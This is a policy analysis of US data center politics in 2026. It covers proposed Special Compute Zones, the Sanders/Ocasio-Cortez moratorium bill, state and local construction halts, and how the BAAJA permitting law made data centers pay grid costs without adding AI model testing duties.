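The calculation leaves out the revenue a developer loses when a slow permit delays its sales or a safety review delays a model's release, and either loss could matter more. A developer waiting for a permit can delay its processor order or send the processors to another site. It then loses sales instead of leaving processors idle, and those sales may be worth more or less than $94 million a month. During a safety review, the processors can keep working on the next model, but the company still loses revenue from the delayed one. A developer might therefore accept $165 million of testing costs but refuse a deal that let officials hold back its best model for three months.

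A zone also has to actually save companies time, or they have no reason to accept any safety duties. Perkins Coie warns that building on federal land may be slower than the industry needs because agencies must weigh environmental, cultural and local interests. The Energy Department's own leases have been slow to complete.

### Would companies take the deal, and would it last?

Developers can build on private land, and the largest already do. Anthropic asked for federal land only as an option alongside private sites, when it would help with permits. A voluntary bargain may therefore attract companies that already have good security and testing, while careless ones decline it. The government could reduce this problem by offering things that are scarce everywhere, such as turbines or protection from lawsuits. But a rich company can still pay more to get what it needs during a shortage, so only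 a law that applies to all frontier developers would remove the problem.

Faster permits are also losing their value as something to trade. Chow (2026), in *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway' to the AI Data Center*, reported in November that environmentalists were attacking a bipartisan bill to speed up permitting. If Congress helps everyone, agencies have less to offer companies that accept extra duties. Washington does accept the principle of attaching conditions to its help. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* describes federal support in early 2026 as conditional, though the title suggests that the conditions mainly concern money.

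Building abroad is a more limited way to avoid the commitments. The Gulf states offer cheap energy and large investment funds, and in May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the same size as one of IFP's zones. But American companies would still need American chips there. The government can make export licenses depend on security, so it could ask for similar commitments at home and abroad. IFP also expects companies to prefer the United States for its engineers and its protection against theft.

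A safety commitment tied to one site may not cover a developer's most dangerous model. The developer might train that model on private land in Texas and use its federal site for routine work. It could also split a training run across several data centers, or copy the finished weights from a secure building to a less secure one. The government could close this gap by requiring any company that accepts a lease to agree to tests of all its frontier models. Some companies would reject a lease with such broad terms. The requirement would also be easier to challenge in court than a term about the site itself, unless Congress had clearly authorized it.

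A later president could abandon the terms, as Trump did with Biden's order. Signed leases would give companies some protection, because they could sue if the government took back the land. The public would have no such protection if a company and the new administration agreed to drop the testing duty, as Intel's case shows. Congress could make the duties harder to drop by writing them into law, requiring agencies to enforce them, and allowing outsiders to sue. Future officials might still set weak tests or assign too few people to run them, but doing so would conflict with the law.

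The hardest question for safety groups is whether to support the deal at all. AI Now wants to stop most data center construction and would rather ban private data centers from federal land. It drafted conditions in case a ban is impossible, but insists that they should not become an excuse for new subsidies. People who fear that AI is advancing too quickly worry that if a zone lets a company train a more powerful model a year earlier, good security at the site may not make up for the lost time to prepare.

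Supporters of a bargain can reply that companies will build anyway, so it is better to get something in return. This is a good argument for attaching duties to benefits that the government already plans to give, but a weaker one for offering new benefits. A company will accept burdensome duties only if the benefit significantly changes its plans, and most of the benefits on offer would do that by giving it more computing power sooner. A safety group that sees faster progress as the danger would then be securing tests by speeding up what it most wants to prevent. Liability protection is a partial exception because it need not speed up any particular construction project, but it would still make investment in AI more attractive.

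## Can blocking data centers force Congress to pass safety laws?

Blocking data centers has not yet led Congress to pass a safety law. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would halt construction nationwide until Congress regulates AI, but it is unlikely to become law soon. Many towns and one state have imposed their own halts, mostly over concerns about electricity bills, water and land. These halts generally set no conditions on AI models. The threat of a national halt could still make companies more willing to accept a modest safety law, though lawmakers may find it easier to satisfy voters by protecting them from higher electricity bills.

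### The Moratorium Act

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. The bill would bar data center construction until Congress imposed duties on all companies, whereas a Special Compute Zone would offer faster construction to companies that accept extra duties.

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* defines an AI data center broadly. A site counts if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its purpose, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. These thresholds are low for AI. Twenty megawatts is about a fiftieth of the capacity of the largest AI data center operating in November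 2026, and one of Nvidia's 72-processor racks draws more than five times the rack threshold. In *Pausing isn't policy*, an article in Asterisk, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge points out that ordinary business and cloud data centers can have the same features.

From the day the Act took effect, companies could not start, continue or upgrade an AI data center. Server racks are part of the definition, so a court might treat installing new chips as an upgrade. The halt would end only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

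- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers benefit from AI, through policies to prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth;
- new data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- affected communities can approve or reject new data centers, which must create union jobs and get no subsidies.

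Congress would also have to expressly end the halt. Passing the FRONTIER Act would not meet the terms, because the approval requirement goes well beyond the audits and outside assessments in that bill. Safety groups that supported the halt to get model testing would also have to wait for Congress to settle questions about jobs, climate and union labor.

However, one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the halt without passing any of the listed laws. The conditions are therefore more a political demand than a legal guarantee.

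The Act is also meant to stop construction from moving abroad. The Commerce Secretary would have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI use to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has all of these laws, so the ban would at first cover close allies as well as China.

During and after the halt, the Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, covering its finances, water, electricity, emissions, noise and wages. The secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the information. The reports would not cover the models that companies train or run there, which is strange because the bill is meant to force regulation of models.

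### Where the bill stands

Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. The sponsors seem to have changed their emphasis by then. In March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, listed "the future of humanity" among what harmful AI products threaten. In the matching passage, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office, has "long-term economic and social stability" instead. She still referred to AI's "existential harm" elsewhere in the announcement.

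The same day, Siegel (2026), in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, reported that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, had called for a national halt. His support was the most important gain in the House for the bill's sponsors. But a week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, reported that the committee was not considering a halt.

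Pallone told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that he would first seek "federal guardrails" and keep the halt as a threat in case he could not get them. That is the leverage tactic, but his guardrails were pollution rules, siting standards, and protection for ratepayers. He did not mention testing AI models. Democratic leaders did not back him. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said he had not taken that position, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told union leaders that Democrats had not said "Don't build data centers."

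Support grew after Democrats won the November midterms. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) describes a press conference on November 17 where current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the bill. One was Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. Another was Chellie Pingree, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department. She spoke about energy prices, the grid and pollution.

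Some Republicans also support halts on data centers. Josh Hawley urged Senate Republicans to pass one before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026). Roger Marshall of Kansas said he would support local halts.

Sanders's bill will expire with this Congress in early January 2027. A Democratic House might pass a new version, but Democrats would need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump supports rapid construction. In early December, a month after the election, Congress passed a law to speed up permitting.

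### State and local halts

Opponents have done much better outside Washington. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reported in July that at least 100 localities had approved halts and at least 15 states had considered them. On July 14, New York became the first state to impose one, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers using at least 50 megawatts, while officials considered new rules. Maine's legislature had passed a halt in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support.

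On June 2, 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved Measure NDC, which permanently bans data centers in the city. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), it was the first such ban that American voters enacted.

| Measure | What it stops | What ends it | Duties on AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium Act (proposed) | Building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country | A law ending the halt, which is meant to follow the listed reforms | Federal approval before release |
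| New York's Executive Order 62 | State environmental permits for data centers of at least 50 megawatts | The end of the pause, after up to a year | None |
| Maine's bill (vetoed) | Permits for large data centers | A date in November 2027 | None |
| Monterey Park's Measure NDC | Data centers within the city | Nothing, unless the city changes its law | None |

The biggest round of votes came on November 3. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that only one result, in Harwood, North Dakota, favored the industry, and that 77 percent of voters opposed data center development. Citizens rather than elected officials initiated more than half of the measures.

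The measures varied in strength. Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), counts bans and megawatt limits, but also rezoning votes, voter-approval requirements, and nonbinding advisory questions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that an opposition group in Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. It counts votes in thirteen states, more than the other reports, perhaps because it includes different kinds of measures. It also notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses.

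These local votes are weak evidence of what the whole country wants, because places with an unpopular project nearby are more likely to hold a vote and to vote against data centers.

### Worries about data centers and worries about AI

National polls also find strong support for a halt, though the results depend on the question. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports a May 2026 survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies. In the survey, 49 percent supported a moratorium on building new data centers, 16 percent opposed it, 27 percent took neither side, and 8 percent did not know. Sanders's claim after the midterms that most Americans want a halt slightly overstates the support found in this survey.

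The same voters were much less hostile to a data center near their own home, which 38 percent would support and 34 percent would oppose. At least 15 percent of voters therefore supported a halt without opposing a data center nearby. They may have wanted time to settle the terms of construction.

Gallup found much more local opposition than Milltown did. Teirstein and Yoder report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that 70 percent of Americans in Gallup's polling opposed building AI data centers locally, including 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. Gallup asked about AI data centers, while Milltown asked about data centers in general, which might explain some of the difference. More than a quarter of Milltown's respondents also took neither side or did not know.

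People's reasons for objecting are less clear. Only 8 percent of the opponents in Milltown's survey knew of a data center near their home. Axios takes this as a sign that data centers have come to symbolize a wider anger about AI, but people can also worry about electricity prices without living near a data center.

More direct evidence suggests that people oppose data centers mainly for local reasons. *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, an article by the journalist Kai Williams in Understanding AI, describes a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, where more than 100 people spoke against a data center until after 2 a.m. Almost two-thirds of them mentioned water. Andy Masley, a blogger who disputes common claims about data centers' water use but worries about advanced AI, discusses a poll by the news site Heatmap that asked opponents for their reasons in their own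 words. Very few gave a reason related to AI safety.

Local governments' rules fit this pattern. The Federation of American Scientists reviewed 42 local measures, 33 of them from 2026, and found that the common concerns were noise, water and household electricity rates. Fourteen were temporary halts and 23 were zoning rules. The group also looked at 12 state actions, which mostly dealt with who pays for power, water and the grid. The group mentions no requirements for AI models in its account of these rules.

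Cities have few tools for regulating models. They can decide what a developer builds on a site, but they lack clear authority over a model trained there and the experts to test it. When they negotiate with developers, they ask for local benefits. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, the developers of two data center campuses agreed to pay $20 million, half to a foundation and half to a clean energy fund.

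A few states regulate models, but they have done so through separate bills. New York passed its transparency law for frontier developers before Hochul paused permits. The pause will end within a year, whether or not Congress passes a safety law.

### The case for a halt as leverage

Supporters argue that halting data center construction is the strongest leverage available to people without money or political connections. In *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech*, Taylor and Levin (2026) reject the complaint that data centers distract from the "real fight" over AI. They argue that AI companies can ignore petitions but need buildings, which people can block. They quote the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout: "If you want democratic governance of AI, block datacenters." Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* calls a halt "the only leverage we have" to force democratic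 control.

A halt to data center construction would create leverage for safety laws by changing what happens if Congress does nothing. Today, companies keep building during a deadlock, so those that dislike regulation can wait. Under the Moratorium Act, a deadlock would stop construction, so the companies themselves would ask Congress for a law.

Even a bill that fails could have some of this effect by making a modest law look better to the industry. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. He thought the White House was taking a risk by relying on very limited regulation, and said that if that approach failed, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." He was warning the industry about its alternatives, not endorsing the bill. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* notes that Anthropic has backed Carson's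 group with $20 million.

Suppose a developer expects a safety law to cost it $200 million and a national halt to cost it $10 billion. The developer should prefer the law if rejecting it would raise the chance of a halt by more than two percentage points. The threat of a halt can therefore work even if a halt is unlikely, as long as developers believe it could happen. In the spring, one forecaster quoted by Understanding AI put the bill's chance of passing at "less than zero". The threat is more believable now that Hawley and several senior House Democrats support a halt.

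Companies' behavior gives mixed evidence of how seriously they take efforts to block data centers. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, which first called for a national halt in October 2025, saw the industry's election spending as a sign that it felt threatened. Masley thinks the companies are not very worried, because they usually move a project instead of fighting local opponents. Both observations could be true, since a company may worry about Congress but find it easy to avoid a single town.

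The larger problem is that a Congress willing to pass the Moratorium Act could probably pass a safety law directly. The same president would have to sign either one. A moratorium would be easier to pass only if it attracted lawmakers who care about electricity bills or land but not about AI models. There are many such lawmakers, but they would have little reason to keep the moratorium in place until Congress had also agreed on model approval.

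Construction workers are another possible source of leverage. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that the unions building data centers are in a good position to make demands about safety and jobs. They could threaten to withhold work that the companies need soon, and they wouldn't need an act of Congress to do it. But a national halt to construction would take that work away, which helps explain why the proposal divides the labor movement.

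### How much a halt would slow AI

During a halt, companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, find more efficient methods, and prepare power supplies for when construction resumed. If the Act counted new chips as upgrades, it would still limit growth considerably, but a year without construction would probably delay frontier models by less than a year. A halt might also protect the leading companies from rivals that had not yet built much.

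State halts would do far less. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year state ban would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, assuming companies built none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. In practice, they would build many of them in other states. Frontier training happens on perhaps a dozen campuses, and Masley knew of no ban that had blocked one. He thinks most halts would make AI slower and more expensive for users but do little to limit the most dangerous training runs.

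Local opposition can stop data center projects. Taylor and Levin report that opponents blocked or stalled 48 projects worth about $156 billion in 2025, though Heatmap counted only just over 25 that developers canceled after local opposition. Some developers tried again elsewhere. One withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar data center about a hundred miles away.

Strong developers can also win in court. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, describe a project in Saline Township, Michigan, backed by OpenAI and Oracle. Local officials voted against it, but the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and obtained a settlement that let them build. (Nathan Sanders, the coauthor, is not the senator.)

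Construction could also move abroad. In Asterisk, Purser gives the example of Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 while construction continued elsewhere in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. If data centers left the United States, the government would lose some of its power to regulate them.

The Act's export rule is a partial answer. The United States has a lot of control over other countries' supply of chips, whereas Singapore had none over its neighbors' supply. Masley thinks the backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety overall, but that a national halt with strict export controls might be good policy. Purser, however, objects to making other countries adopt American labor and environmental priorities before they can buy chips. Many would refuse, and a long ban would give them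 a reason to develop their own chips.

### Partisanship and cheaper power

Some people who want safety laws fear that a halt led by Sanders would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause. Purser warns that this could happen just when safety "needs bipartisan legitimacy", and calls the bill a "progressive policy grab bag". A conservative who might support model testing could reject a package that also requires union labor and shared wealth.

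A reader replied to Purser that the mixture could be useful. People who already worry about jobs or the environment may listen to warnings about AI from a politician who takes their concerns seriously. Supporters of new housing show how this might work, since developers, free-market advocates and some socialists back the same reforms for different reasons.

So far, opposition to data centers has not become strictly partisan. Hawley supports a halt, and ten Ohio communities have passed restrictions by wide margins. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes how Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, cohosted a data center protest as part of her campaign to organize conservatives against AI companies. Safety legislation has not become a purely left-wing cause either, since the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties.

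But it may be too early to judge. Teirstein and Yoder compare data centers to fracking, a method of drilling for gas that many Republicans also opposed at first. After New York banned fracking in 2014, the issue became partisan, and only five states ban it today.

Members of the coalition also disagree about AI itself. Safety advocates fear AI because they expect it to become extremely capable, while some labor activists think companies exaggerate its abilities. The journalist Brian Merchant told Williams that Bernie Sanders's warnings about extinction were alienating parts of the labor left. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders go further, describing the political fight over catastrophic risk as mostly marketing by rival AI companies. They support local opposition to data centers but worry that it obscures the companies' growing economic and political power. They would limit that power through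 taxes on AI computing, state regulation and publicly controlled AI.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes the bill, thinks Sanders started with the data center halt and then looked for reasons to support it. Omaar writes in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* that a bill truly meant for AI safety would require model evaluations, red-team tests and transparency. This is a good objection to a permanent halt, but it overlooks that Sanders wants a temporary one to force Congress to act. Congress has considered evaluations and transparency since 2023 without passing a frontier safety law.

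Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* complains more sharply that the sponsors and other Democrats have themselves helped block federal AI legislation. The dispute over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws explains much of this opposition, and a halt on data centers would not settle it. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* supports a halt and would add a provision against preemption. Companies might then have to accept safety duties without getting what they want most, relief from state laws.

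The greatest risk for safety advocates may be that their allies get what they want and stop fighting. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia supports a statewide halt, but he would lift it for projects that avoid higher bills, pollution and secret deals with developers. If companies pay for their own power and reduce noise, people who objected to bills and noise will have little reason to continue. The companies could afford these changes, and their models would remain unregulated.

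Masley fears politicians would then get credit for being tough on AI without regulating any models. Voters might see a halt as the tough position and a testing law as a second, less necessary AI bill. He admits he is unsure, and the public could get both a halt and a testing law. So far, though, the House has moved faster on electricity costs than on models.

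## What conditions did Congress attach when it sped up construction in 2026?

When Congress sped up federal permitting in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, it also directed regulators to make data centers pay for the power and grid equipment they need. The official summary of the law lists no duty to test AI models, report on them or protect their weights. The cost requirements probably succeeded because the senators who wrote the bill led the committees in charge of power, and because the requirements don't limit which models companies can release.

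### From a pledge to a House bill

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and other companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the White House's promise that data centers would not raise household electricity bills. TechRadar describes the pledge as voluntary and says it gives little detail about what the signers would pay for. Patel (2026), in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, reported that the White House expanded the pledge in July while a House committee was working to turn it into law.

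The committee's bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would have amended a 1978 utilities law to make state regulators consider a new standard for large electricity users, according to Quartz (2026). Under the standard, data centers would pay for the power plants and lines built to serve them. States could have rejected it, so the bill itself would not have made any data center pay. The sponsors were Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone, the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat, both supported the bill, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*.

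The House passed the ratepayer protection bill 417–3 in September. That margin is rare for a bill on a disputed subject, perhaps partly because this one changed so little. Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, cites the research firm ClearView Energy Partners, which thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a growing trend of states setting special rates for large users.

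Some Democrats and activists wanted Congress to do more. Representative Paul Tonko of New York thought it would be a mistake to stop there, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. The article also quotes Jim Walsh of Food & Water Watch, who said of the bill, "This is not it." In the Senate, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Energy Committee, blocked the bill because he considered it too weak.

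Heinrich's own bill, the GRID Savings Act, called for FERC, the federal energy regulator, to write binding rules for customers drawing 150 megawatts or more. Several developers had offered to pay for grid upgrades, "but that's just a promise", according to a summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Latitude Media points out that Heinrich's bill covered only transmission, the long-distance part of the grid, while the House bill also covered power plants and local lines.

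| Measure | Who acts | Costs covered | Does it bind data centers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge (March) | The companies | Power and grid upgrades, in general terms | No |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (passed only the House) | State regulators | Power plants, transmission and local lines | Only in states that adopt the standard |
| GRID Savings Act (Heinrich's proposal) | FERC | Transmission | Yes, from 150 megawatts |
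| BAAJA (law since December) | Mainly FERC | Electric service and equipment built for the site | Yes, largely through rules FERC has yet to write |

### How BAAJA passed

Heinrich got his binding rules by putting them in a much larger bill that Republicans wanted. He introduced S. 5653 on September 30 with Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, Mike Lee of Utah and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island (U.S. Senate, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026). The Senate later moved the text into H.R. 2347, a House tax bill from March 2025. The votes were 62–33 in the Senate on November 19 and 249–176 in the House on December 1 (LegiList, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2025).

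The bill took nine weeks from introduction to signature. Blum (2026) notes in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that permitting reform had previously stalled in Congress for decades. Trump called the bill a "BIG WIN" for American energy. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) presents it as a law for faster permits, lower costs and jobs.

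### Reviews, deadlines and lawsuits

BAAJA makes it less likely that a project needs a federal environmental review under NEPA. The official summary on LegiList explains that the law narrows the kinds of federal action that trigger a review and exempts more types of project. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) gives more detail on the bill as the four senators introduced it:

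- An agency could combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project, though not if they overlap and depend on size or cost.
- A state or tribal review that does the same job could replace the federal one.
- When several agencies share a project, the lead agency would decide what level of review it needs, and the others would have to accept that decision.

A power line might then need no detailed study if one exclusion covers part of the work and another covers the rest.

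The biggest change is to lawsuits. Opponents used to have six years to challenge a federal environmental review, and a judge who found a flaw could cancel the project's approval. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that they now have 150 days, that only those who commented during the public comment period may sue, and that a court can only send a flawed review back to the agency. A developer can therefore keep building while the agency fixes the review. This matters to investors because a late lawsuit could previously stop a half-finished project.

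The law also sets or shortens several deadlines. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their review procedures. Reviews of work in wetlands and of effects on endangered species get tighter time limits, and nationwide water permits last ten years instead of five. As introduced, the bill also set one-year deadlines for permits for more than 40 types of energy project and let developers sue over delays, according to Skeete's short guide for teenagers, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*. Blum adds that the law makes it harder for an administration to revoke a permit.

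Much of this helps data centers only indirectly, by speeding up the gas pipelines and power lines that supply them. Blum still calls it "very much a data center bill", because getting power is the main obstacle to building more data centers.

### What data centers pay

The law covers AI training, AI services, Bitcoin mining and other computing at qualifying sites connected to the high-voltage grid. EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned* (2026) explains that the owners or operators of these sites must pay the full cost of their electric service and of equipment built to serve them, and that utilities may not pass those costs on to other customers. A site that agrees to let the grid cut its supply when power is short can pay less for transmission. States keep their authority over retail electricity. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards,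 2026) reports that Heinrich's office, citing the consulting firm Grid Strategies, estimates that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old policy. The estimate comes from a supporter of the law and depends on rules that do not exist yet.

FERC has until early March 2027, 90 days after the signing, to propose those rules, and then a year to finish them. The final version may not come until March 2028, nine months after agencies have to adopt their faster review procedures, so developers may get the faster reviews well before they have to pay under the new rules.

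### The exemption in S. 5848

The Senate began to loosen the duty to pay for grid upgrades on December 3, the day it became law. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii won unanimous consent to pass S. 5848, which would amend BAAJA to exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services. The House had not voted on the bill by December 4. A vote was likely on December 8, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026).

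Critics say the exemption could cover much more than phone and internet companies. Johnson, who blogs against the law, quotes an analysis by the environmental law group Earthjustice, which thinks "information services" might include all cloud computing and services that run AI models for users, such as ChatGPT and Claude, but says the effect is uncertain. If Earthjustice is right, a company might pay the new rates for a campus where it trains models but not for one where it mostly answers users' questions. Many campuses do both, so companies and utilities would argue about what a site is "primarily" for.

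Supporters may have a narrower purpose, such as leaving out buildings full of telephone switching equipment, which voters were not angry about. That exclusion might be reasonable, but Congress could have made it without a phrase that might also cover AI services.

### Did anyone try to add a duty on AI models?

Published descriptions of BAAJA show no sign of a duty on AI models. There is no known attempt to add one, but there is little evidence about whether anyone tried.

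The bill's seven titles, as introduced, deal with NEPA, clean water, endangered species, "project certainty", electric transmission, energy permitting and historic preservation. The official summary of the version that passed mentions data centers only in connection with electricity costs. According to EconoTimes, the law lists AI training among the activities that make a site's owner responsible for the site's power costs.

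The Senate's record of the introduced bill also lists the existing laws the bill refers to, which are mostly about land, water, energy, wildlife and government procedure. The list does not include the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require reports from AI developers, or the statute that set up NIST, which houses the government's AI model testers. This suggests the bill contains no safety provision, but does not rule one out, because the bill could create a new duty without referring to either law.

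The best-documented attempts to add conditions were amendments on subjects other than AI models. Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, held up the final vote for days to demand amendments, including one that would have banned data centers on public land. Merkley also wanted to stop the administration from canceling clean energy grants for political reasons. According to the Associated Press article *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (ABC News, 2026), Republicans blocked him, and the bill passed without any amendments from rank-and-file senators. The article mentions "a host of amendments" but names only two, so one of the others could have concerned AI models.

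House members had even less chance to change the bill. The House Rules Committee's *Senate amendment to H.R. 2347* (2026) listed the Senate's text for a November 30 meeting, and the next day the House voted on a single motion to accept it. Any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate with only a few weeks left in the session.

Outside Congress, the best-documented opponents were environmental groups and Native nations. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) covers transmission, energy, data centers and environmental protection. Law professor Camacho objected to provisions "from data centers to community input" in *Legal Scholars Raise New Alarms About BAAJA* (2026). These critics had little reason to look for missing rules on AI models.

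The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind Special Compute Zones, was a more likely candidate. IFP's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) calls BAAJA the most comprehensive permitting bill yet. IFP's security terms do not appear in the bill's official summary, whether or not IFP asked the sponsors to include them.

### Why cost duties got through

Electricity costs were visible to voters, and the Associated Press reported that anger over data centers and rising prices helped elect a wave of Democrats in November. But by then many voters were also worried about AI itself. Complaints about electricity bills may have been easier to act on because they have an obvious remedy, which is to make someone else pay. Lawmakers can't tell from general unease about AI whether to require tests, audits or licenses.

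Environmental groups helped make data centers a political problem, but the solution that passed was not theirs. Food & Water Watch, which had worked on the proposal for a national halt to data center construction, thought even the House's cost bill fell short, and most environmental groups opposed BAAJA. Heinrich opposed a halt, arguing in E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* that it would push data centers to "the places with the lowest standards". His cost rules gave Democrats something to offer angry voters without stopping construction.

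Committee jurisdiction is a stronger explanation, at least in the Senate. BAAJA has two divisions, named after the Senate committees on Environment and Public Works and on Energy and Natural Resources. Capito and Whitehouse were the chair and senior Democrat of the first committee, and Lee and Heinrich held the same positions on the second. These four senators could therefore settle both the permits and the payments among themselves. Rules on AI models would mostly have fallen to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed them.

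Committee jurisdiction explains less in the House, where the Energy and Commerce Committee handles both electricity and much of AI policy. Its leaders agreed on data center costs in a few months but reached no similar agreement on AI models. A likely reason is the dispute over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. A federal rule on who pays for a power line could leave state authority over retail electricity intact, but the main federal bills on AI models would have overridden some state laws.

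The cost duty also had a clear legal link to the benefit, because charging a customer for a line built to serve it is ordinary utility regulation. FERC could not impose model tests on the same basis, but Congress could have put a safety duty in the same law, because one law can cover unrelated subjects. BAAJA, for example, exempts some damages for sexual abuse from income tax, apparently because H.R. 2347 began as a tax bill. A safety duty would still have been easier to attack as irrelevant than the cost duty.

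The last candidate is industry consent, since large developers had already promised to pay for their power. When the House committee narrowed its bill to data centers alone, the industry's main trade group, the Data Center Coalition, objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. Its stated reason was that households would still be exposed to costs from other large electricity users. This is a complaint about being singled out, which is much milder than opposing payment altogether.

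Heinrich's objection that an offer to pay is "just a promise" would also apply to companies' voluntary acceptance of safety tests. Yet Congress turned the promise about electricity into law within nine months and left safety testing voluntary.

The cost of complying does not seem to be the main reason for this, because safety duties may well be cheaper. If ten developers each spent $41 million a year on tests, audits and reports, a fairly high guess for a company with 100,000 processors, the total would be $410 million a year. That is about an eighth of the extra $3.5 billion a year that Heinrich's office expects data centers to pay for transmission. The comparison is rough, and the largest developers have many more processors.

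The possible consequences of a duty probably matter more. A company that pays for a new power line gets the power and can plan for the expense, but a safety test might delay or block a release. AI companies can accept a known expense more easily than a government decision about their main product, especially when that decision is based on tests that are still changing.

### Did passing the law use up leverage?

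Democrats had leverage over BAAJA. Fifteen of the 62 senators who voted for it were Democrats, and Republicans alone did not have the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. In the House, 46 Democrats voted yes, and the bill would have lost 203–222 if they had voted no. Heinrich and Whitehouse used this leverage to get cost rules for data centers and easier approval of the power lines that wind and solar farms need.

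Supporters were also in a hurry. Blum reports that people thought any version of the bill was less likely to pass in 2027, when Democrats will control Congress. The weeks after the election were therefore a good time to ask for something in return for a vote, such as a safety duty, but that opportunity has passed.

The bill may not have given safety advocates much of a chance, though. The senators whose votes mattered cared about power lines and household bills, and none is known to have asked for model tests. Adding tests would also have brought the preemption dispute into a bill that had avoided it. Some Democrats who wanted tougher AI rules might have voted no anyway because of the environmental provisions.

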